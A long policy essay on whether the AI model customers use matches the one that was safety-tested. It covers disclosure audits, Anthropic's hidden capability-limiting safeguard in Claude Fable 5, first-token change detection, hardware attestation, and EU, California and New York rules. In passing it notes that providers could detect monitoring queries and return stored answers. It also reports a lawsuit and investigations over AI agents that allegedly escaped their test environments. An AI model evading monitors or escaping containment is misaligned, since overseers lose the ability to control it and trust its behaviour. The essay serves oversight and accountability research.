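Most developers publish safety results, but outsiders can't connect those results to the model that answers their requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which tested system that is.

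Anthropic was the only developer that named the tested snapshot, which Abraham and Bucknall count as a partial success. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version. But for some dangerous abilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but it means some of the scores come from models that customers don't use.

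The zero in the last row means that no developer offers outsiders proof of which version produced an answer. When an API returns a version name, the customer has to trust the company that the name is correct. A developer could run every test on the right snapshot, publish everything and still fail this question, so the zero is not evidence that any developer served a different model from the one it tested.

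The totals also depend on which practices the scorecard counts. None of the 29 questions gives credit for publishing weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, although published weights are the easiest to verify. Meta's API was also in preview or had a waiting list during parts of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

Companies can also serve the same model differently, so a safety score from one service may not hold on another. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision.

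One host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that fixed, checkable versions are practical. A hash is better than a date in a model's name, but customers can't hash the files on Replicate's servers, so they still have to trust the company to run the version the hash identifies.

Outside testing could fill some of these gaps, but the terms of service discourage it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. Five other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibit using their models to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these broader rules could extend to benchmarking. So the count of six restrictive developers depends partly on how one reads the contracts.

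A separate audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 provided a full chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from the evaluated version to the version people use. A scoring mistake is less likely because the two audits agree, but both relied on public documents and could have missed the same private safeguards.

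The second audit also included four small experiments on running systems. In three of them, the researchers studied answers that steer a user towards safety without refusing, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, and differences between languages within one service. In the fourth, they sent the same requests for 30 days, using settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The researchers could not tell what caused the variation, because a new model, a new filter and different hardware can all look the same from outside.

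### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the system card a safeguard that made the model's answers less useful without notifying users. The safeguard applied to requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or the systems that train them. Anthropic's other new safeguards openly passed requests to an older model.

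Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer it, and training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

An outsider would have had little chance of discovering the safeguard by testing. If 0.03% of ordinary requests set it off, a tester who sent 1,000 of them would have had a 26% chance of setting it off at least once. Even then, the tester would have seen only a somewhat poor answer, which any model sometimes gives. People knew about the safeguard because Anthropic described it in a 319-page document and some of them read it.

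Researchers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic on safety, objected strongly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10 that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard visible. Starting that week, flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for any refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. A hidden one can be narrower, and the company wanted to release the model quickly with few false alarms. The trade-off is real, but customers who don't know that an answer was deliberately weakened can't appeal or look for help elsewhere.

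Anthropic amended the system card on June 11. The changelog at the front lists the sections that changed and summarizes the new text, which describes a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model, but it doesn't quote the old text. Readers who want the original wording have to find an old copy of the card or an article that quoted it. A later section still mentions that the first version of the safeguard changed the model's abilities while it was running, but neither that section nor the changelog mentions that Anthropic had hidden this from users. The changelog does link to a post from the company's developer account.

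The original wording matters because accounts of it already differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the first version would default to a less capable model. But according to the passage Willison preserved, Fable would not fall back to a different model.

Anthropic changed the card again on June 25, correcting the alignment risk rating in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The entry for this change gives both ratings and the reason.

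### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can at least find out that something has changed by regularly sending the same requests and comparing the answers. But models often answer the same request differently, and running a large test every hour is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap method, called B3IT, that needs only the first token of each answer.

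To produce a token, a model gives every possible token a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. At a very low temperature, the token with the highest score almost always wins. If the best token has a score of 10 and the next has 8, a tiny change to the model makes no visible difference.

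Suppose that two tokens are tied with scores of 10, so each appears half the time. Slight retraining then raises one score to 10.01. At a temperature of 0.001, that token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, which almost never appears in the answers. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with such a tie a border input. Exact ties are common in practice because computers round numbers and the calculations vary slightly from run to run, although in theory they should almost never occur.

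The method works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times, to record which tokens appear and how often.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the tokens with the record.

In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token appears in the old sample and not in the new one, or the reverse. Suppose the model has k tied tokens, all equally likely, and the auditor took n₁ samples at the start and n₂ at the check. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most

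k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If the model has changed, the chance of missing it is at most

p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂

where p₁ is the share of the old tokens that the new version also produces, and p₂ is the share of the new tokens that the old version produced.

If two tokens are tied and the auditor takes 50 samples at the start and three at the check, the chance of missing a change that removes one of the tokens is one in 2⁵⁰. But three samples from an unchanged model will all be the same token 25% of the time, and a check that used only one prompt would then give a false alarm.

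Using five prompts solves most of this problem. If the prompts behave independently, the chance that all five show only one token by luck is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. An auditor who checked every hour would still get about nine false alarms a year. In practice, the researchers average the differences over the five prompts. When they monitored real services, they counted a change only if the pattern held for at least four days before and after it.

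Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, which they altered by retraining, adding noise or deleting weights. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best competing method that also used only the text of the answers reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change was one step of retraining.

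The researchers then watched 53 endpoints (each one a particular model at a particular provider) for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them in its public change log. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights. Nobody has confirmed what happened in most of the other cases.

An earlier method from the same group is cheaper still, at $0.14 a year, but it needs the API to return token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, did so. Using this method, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

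Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers, which serve mostly open models, had about 1.1. This suggests that the larger number of endpoints serving open models was not the only reason. Customers who choose an open model because they can inspect its files may therefore see more changes than OpenAI's customers, unless they run the model themselves.

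These methods have several limitations. A changed first token could mean new weights, a new system prompt or a new graphics processor, and it doesn't show whether the change is dangerous or harmless. Some services hide the model's reasoning, including the first token. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and return stored answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks more expensive, though OpenAI's own API had no such minimum.

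The prompts also have nothing to do with safety. A filter that reacts only to biology questions wouldn't change the answer to a one-letter prompt, and neither would the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. An alarm gives an auditor a reason to rerun a safety test, but a year without alarms doesn't show that a model's safeguards have stayed the same.

A company's own staff can also miss errors. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Chauvin and colleagues give this as one reason for continuous monitoring, which companies could also run on their own APIs.

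### Proving which weights a server runs

Hardware attestation goes further, because it could prove that a server is running particular weights. It relies on a protected area of a computer, as in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. Even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter what that area contains. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor measures the software that it loads there and signs the result with a key that leads back to the manufacturer. For a language model, the full procedure could be:

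1. The server starts, and the processor hashes the software that will run the model.
2. That software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the report.
3. The processor signs the report, and the graphics processor (GPU) signs one of its own.
4. The customer checks the signatures, compares the hash of the weights with the one in the system card, and sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

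The company can do this without revealing the weights, since nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. If an auditor had tested the model in the same kind of protected area, the hash in the audit would match the hash from the server, completing the chain of custody between the audited model and the one being served.

The second step is essential because the standard reports don't cover it. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU's report shows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product running in its protected mode, but not which model the chip is running. *C8s* (2026), a design for large groups of servers, combines the GPU's report with the main processor's so that a customer can check both together.

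The report can also describe weights that the model never used, if somebody swaps the file after the software hashes it but before the GPU loads it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the same GPU that runs the model, which would close this gap and avoid the slow step of sending the weights through the main processor.

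Memory limited the prototype, but it is less of an obstacle on newer hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also protect the connections between GPUs, so a company can spread a large model over several GPUs.

Customers of the largest companies can't use any of this yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates attested use of a model as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three more years of work. Neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers it for running models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document it. The timetable is an informed guess, since one author assigned the study's 20 ratings and a second person checked seven of them.

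Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. These are mathematical proofs that can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a busy service.

Companies usually adopt protected hardware to keep a customer's data safe from whoever runs the servers. But an audit examines the company that runs the servers, and that company has physical access to the machines. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own servers. Attestation would probably be more convincing from an ordinary company, which has fewer resources and more to lose from being caught.

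The attested hash also has to cover more than the weights. If it covered only the weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would pass the same check, although one has safeguards that the other lacks. A company could include the system prompt, filters and routing rules in the hash, and record each new hash in a transparency log. It would have to publish a new hash whenever it adjusted a filter, which might happen every week.

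If Anthropic had attested all of Fable 5 in this way, replacing the hidden safeguard in June would have produced a new hash, and customers would have known the date of the change. But they could have learned what the old safeguard did only from the original system card or an auditor who had read the code.

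## Who could act on the record, and under what rules?

An outsider who finds a deleted warning can publicise it, but usually can't make the developer explain the change. Regulators and courts can, if a law covers the document. The main laws for the largest AI models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None requires developers to keep old versions of their safety documents public.

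| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Public safety documents | Summaries, in some cases | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same as California |
| Old versions | Companies that sign the Code keep them for 10 years, mainly for regulators | No duty to keep them public | No duty to keep them public |
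| Enforcement | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Open-weight models | Some exemptions, unless the model poses systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption |

### Europe's records for regulators

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Stricter safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, but companies can choose another, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

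Companies that sign the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* must update their documentation when relevant facts change, including when they update a model, and keep the previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal instead. Under the current rule, if a model stayed on the market for twelve years, its provider could discard the early documentation while people were still using the model.

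The public has no right to see these old versions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that signatories share the documents with authorities on request, and that the Code only encourages signatories to publish some of the information.

The Code's rules for safety reports come closer to a proper version history. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers only models with systemic risk, requires a Model Report for each one. When a signatory updates the report, it must add a changelog with a version number, the date, and what changed and why. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the report must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave. A regulator could compare that description with the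 model's behaviour after an update. The full report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They still have to obey the Act, but the explicit instruction to keep previous versions is in the Code.

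### California and New York

SB 53 makes more information public than the EU's rules do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts its public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

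The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. A developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. It doesn't have to publish the old text or mark the differences, so it could replace the file at the same address and add a paragraph of reasons.

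Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, so an old version of the framework can be decisive evidence. To prove a violation in March, the attorney general needs the framework that applied in March. The law requires developers to keep only the unredacted versions of passages they black out, and only for five years. The attorney general could probably demand older versions in an investigation, but a copy saved by an outsider would show what the public could read at the time.

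A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The law sets no procedure for correcting a report, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A dated correction would be useful evidence of good faith.

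Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A false score for hallucination or social bias would normally fall outside this rule, no matter how many customers relied on it.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although a case could involve several violations. Frontier developers with less revenue also have a duty not to mislead the public, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them, so they face no fine under this law.

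Employees may be the most likely to notice a change that leaves no public trace. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it is breaking the law.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's publication rules almost word for word and bars lawsuits by private citizens. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the original act had required an annual independent audit with a redacted public report, but the amended act dropped this requirement.

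The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That office could probably order developers to keep a public archive of their old frameworks without a new law. California's SB 53 grants no similar power. Congress could still override both states, and in March 2026 the White House was urging it to do so.

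### Most open models fall below the thresholds

Neither state exempts open-weight models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, among other things, which describes uploading it to a model hub. Most open models escape the law because developers trained them with too little computing power. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

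where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The updated Phi-3 had 3.8 billion weights and 4.9 trillion tokens, so C is about 1.1 × 10²³, roughly 900 times below the state threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below the American one.

Europe also exempts qualifying open-source models from the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. Chae and colleagues therefore see a gap in the rules for open models. This gap is a problem for anyone who wants to use version histories, because these laws mostly don't cover the models with the best public histories, and many of the models they do cover are available only through an API.

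People can also change an open model after its release, so the developer may know little about an incident involving a modified copy. A memo by Hochul, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows the developer to explain the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. Hashes would show whether the weights involved match the ones the developer released.

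### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case based on an earlier version of an AI safety document. The closest case began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's introduction compares what OpenAI told the public with what it allegedly did, and does not accuse the company of rewriting a safety document.

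Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These laws have no computing threshold and let him seek more than a fine. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges.

A case like this depends on what a company promised, when it promised it, and what it knew at the time. Saved copies can establish the wording and dates, but the evidence of what the company knew is in its internal records. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab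 has identified. The case is a few weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

The European Commission may act next. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The reported concern is again agents that broke out of their test environments, rather than revised documents.

### Which changes must a developer disclose?

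The laws use words such as "material", "substantial" and "relevant" without specifying how large a change must be. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". For models, the law requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a version is "substantially modified", so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish a new report. But each company's rule is public, and the company has to follow it.

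Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold is a poor guide to safety, because a short round of training can remove a model's refusals, and a new system prompt takes no training.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers based on what has changed:

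- **Capability:** the model's test scores move past a set threshold, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The developer then has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
- **Behavioural drift:** the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. The developer has to update its documentation.
- **Component change:** the developer changes the system prompt, a filter, the tokenizer, the routing between models or another part of the deployed system. It has to log the change within a fixed time.

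Three ordinary changes show how these would work:

| Change | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a typo in a model card | No | No | No |
| Adding a safety filter | If refusals or scores change enough | If answers change enough | Yes |
| Retraining the weights | If refusals or scores change enough | If answers change enough | Not on the list |

Fixing a typo in a safety document rightly sets off none of the three triggers, but neither would any other edit to the document, because all three concern the model and the software around it. Under this scheme, OpenAI could still delete a sentence from the GPT-4.5 system card, and Anthropic could drop its promise about ASL-4, without having to tell anyone. A fourth trigger could cover any change that adds, weakens or removes a safety claim.

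If developers had to log every change to a system's components, Anthropic would have had to log the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which ordinary test prompts would probably have missed. The disadvantage is that they would also have to log a corrected comma in a system prompt.

Abraham and Bucknall don't list weights among the components they name, perhaps because the other two triggers are meant to cover retraining. But if retraining left a model just below both thresholds, the developer would not have to disclose the change, even though it would have to log a new tokenizer. Adding weights to the list would fix this with little extra work, since the developer would only have to record a new hash and a date.

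Any threshold also needs a large enough test. Suppose the rule is a 5-point change in refusals, and a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests. If a developer tests each version on 50 randomly chosen prompts, an unchanged model will cross the threshold by chance about 25% of the time. With 200 prompts, this falls to about 2%. Abraham and Bucknall call their own thresholds illustrative and leave the final numbers to others. They also expect some developers to tune their models to the official tests. Private or changing questions would make this harder.

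Outsiders need permission to run such tests. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause against competing products, and Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose protecting testing done in good faith for research, audits or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

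### Objections to a mandatory history

A permanent record of every mistake could make developers reluctant to admit any. But some already correct their errors voluntarily. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp score, and xAI used its Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Regulators could encourage such corrections by treating a prompt, dated correction as evidence of good faith.

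The objection is more convincing for new claims. A company's lawyers may prefer the vague disclaimers already common in model cards to a stated refusal rate of 96%, because nobody can prove a vague disclaimer wrong. A rule that preserved old claims without requiring new ones to be specific could therefore make safety documents less useful. SB 53 limits this problem for the largest developers by requiring summaries of test results.

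Developers also worry about security, since a detailed description of a filter can help people get around it. But a public entry can give the date and purpose of a change without explaining how the filter works. California already requires a developer that redacts a passage to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows. The developer could also publish a hash of the full text so that a regulator can later check the text against it. If the passage is short, outsiders could guess the words and test their guesses against the hash, so the developer should add a long random string before hashing.

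Small developers would struggle more with testing than with record-keeping. A model hub keeps their version history for free, and they only have to leave it intact. But a developer can't know whether an update crosses a capability threshold without testing it, so even a harmless update costs money. SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small developers most of this burden by requiring risk summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A lighter rule for everyone else could require hashes, dates and old model cards, but no new tests.

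The last common objection is that important changes will get lost among trivial ones. The danger is real, as one policy tracker showed when it raised alarms over OpenAI's "Keep reading" links. But if developers published only the important changes, they would decide which ones to include, and Anthropic's main list left out the change about ASL-4. It would be better to keep a complete record that software can search, along with a short list of every change to a safety claim. Outsiders could then check the list against the complete record.

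Companies that operate in both Europe and California could put much of this into one policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote an *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It draws on the EU Code and SB 53 and includes a section on updating safety reports.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors much more access than the public has. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

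OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It agreed on a scope of work with each of four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

With enough access, these assessors could check claims that no one can verify from a public history, such as whether OpenAI isolated a model during testing or whether a company left its worst results out of a system card. They could also read drafts and internal test records to find out why a score changed, which would have helped with the GPT-6 Astra launch post.

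Anthropic's comparison of its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks is only partly right. Bank examiners usually work for a public authority that can punish the bank, while METR is a private organisation working under an agreement with Anthropic. It can publish what it finds, but it can't fine the company. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement because they can't see the evidence themselves, but anyone can check an old model card or a hash without a company's permission, even years later.

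The two approaches would work better together. An assessor could compare the hash of the weights a company tested with the hash of the weights on its servers, then sign a short statement and put it in a transparency log. The public would get a dated record of who had checked the match, but someone would have to repeat the check after every update.

It is less clear what an assessor could do if it found that a safety claim was false and the company wanted to keep the finding confidential. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees and may not extend to people who work for another organisation. New York's original RAISE Act protected contractors as well, but the amended version removed that section. Without such a law, the assessor's freedom to go to a regulator depends largely on its agreement with the company.
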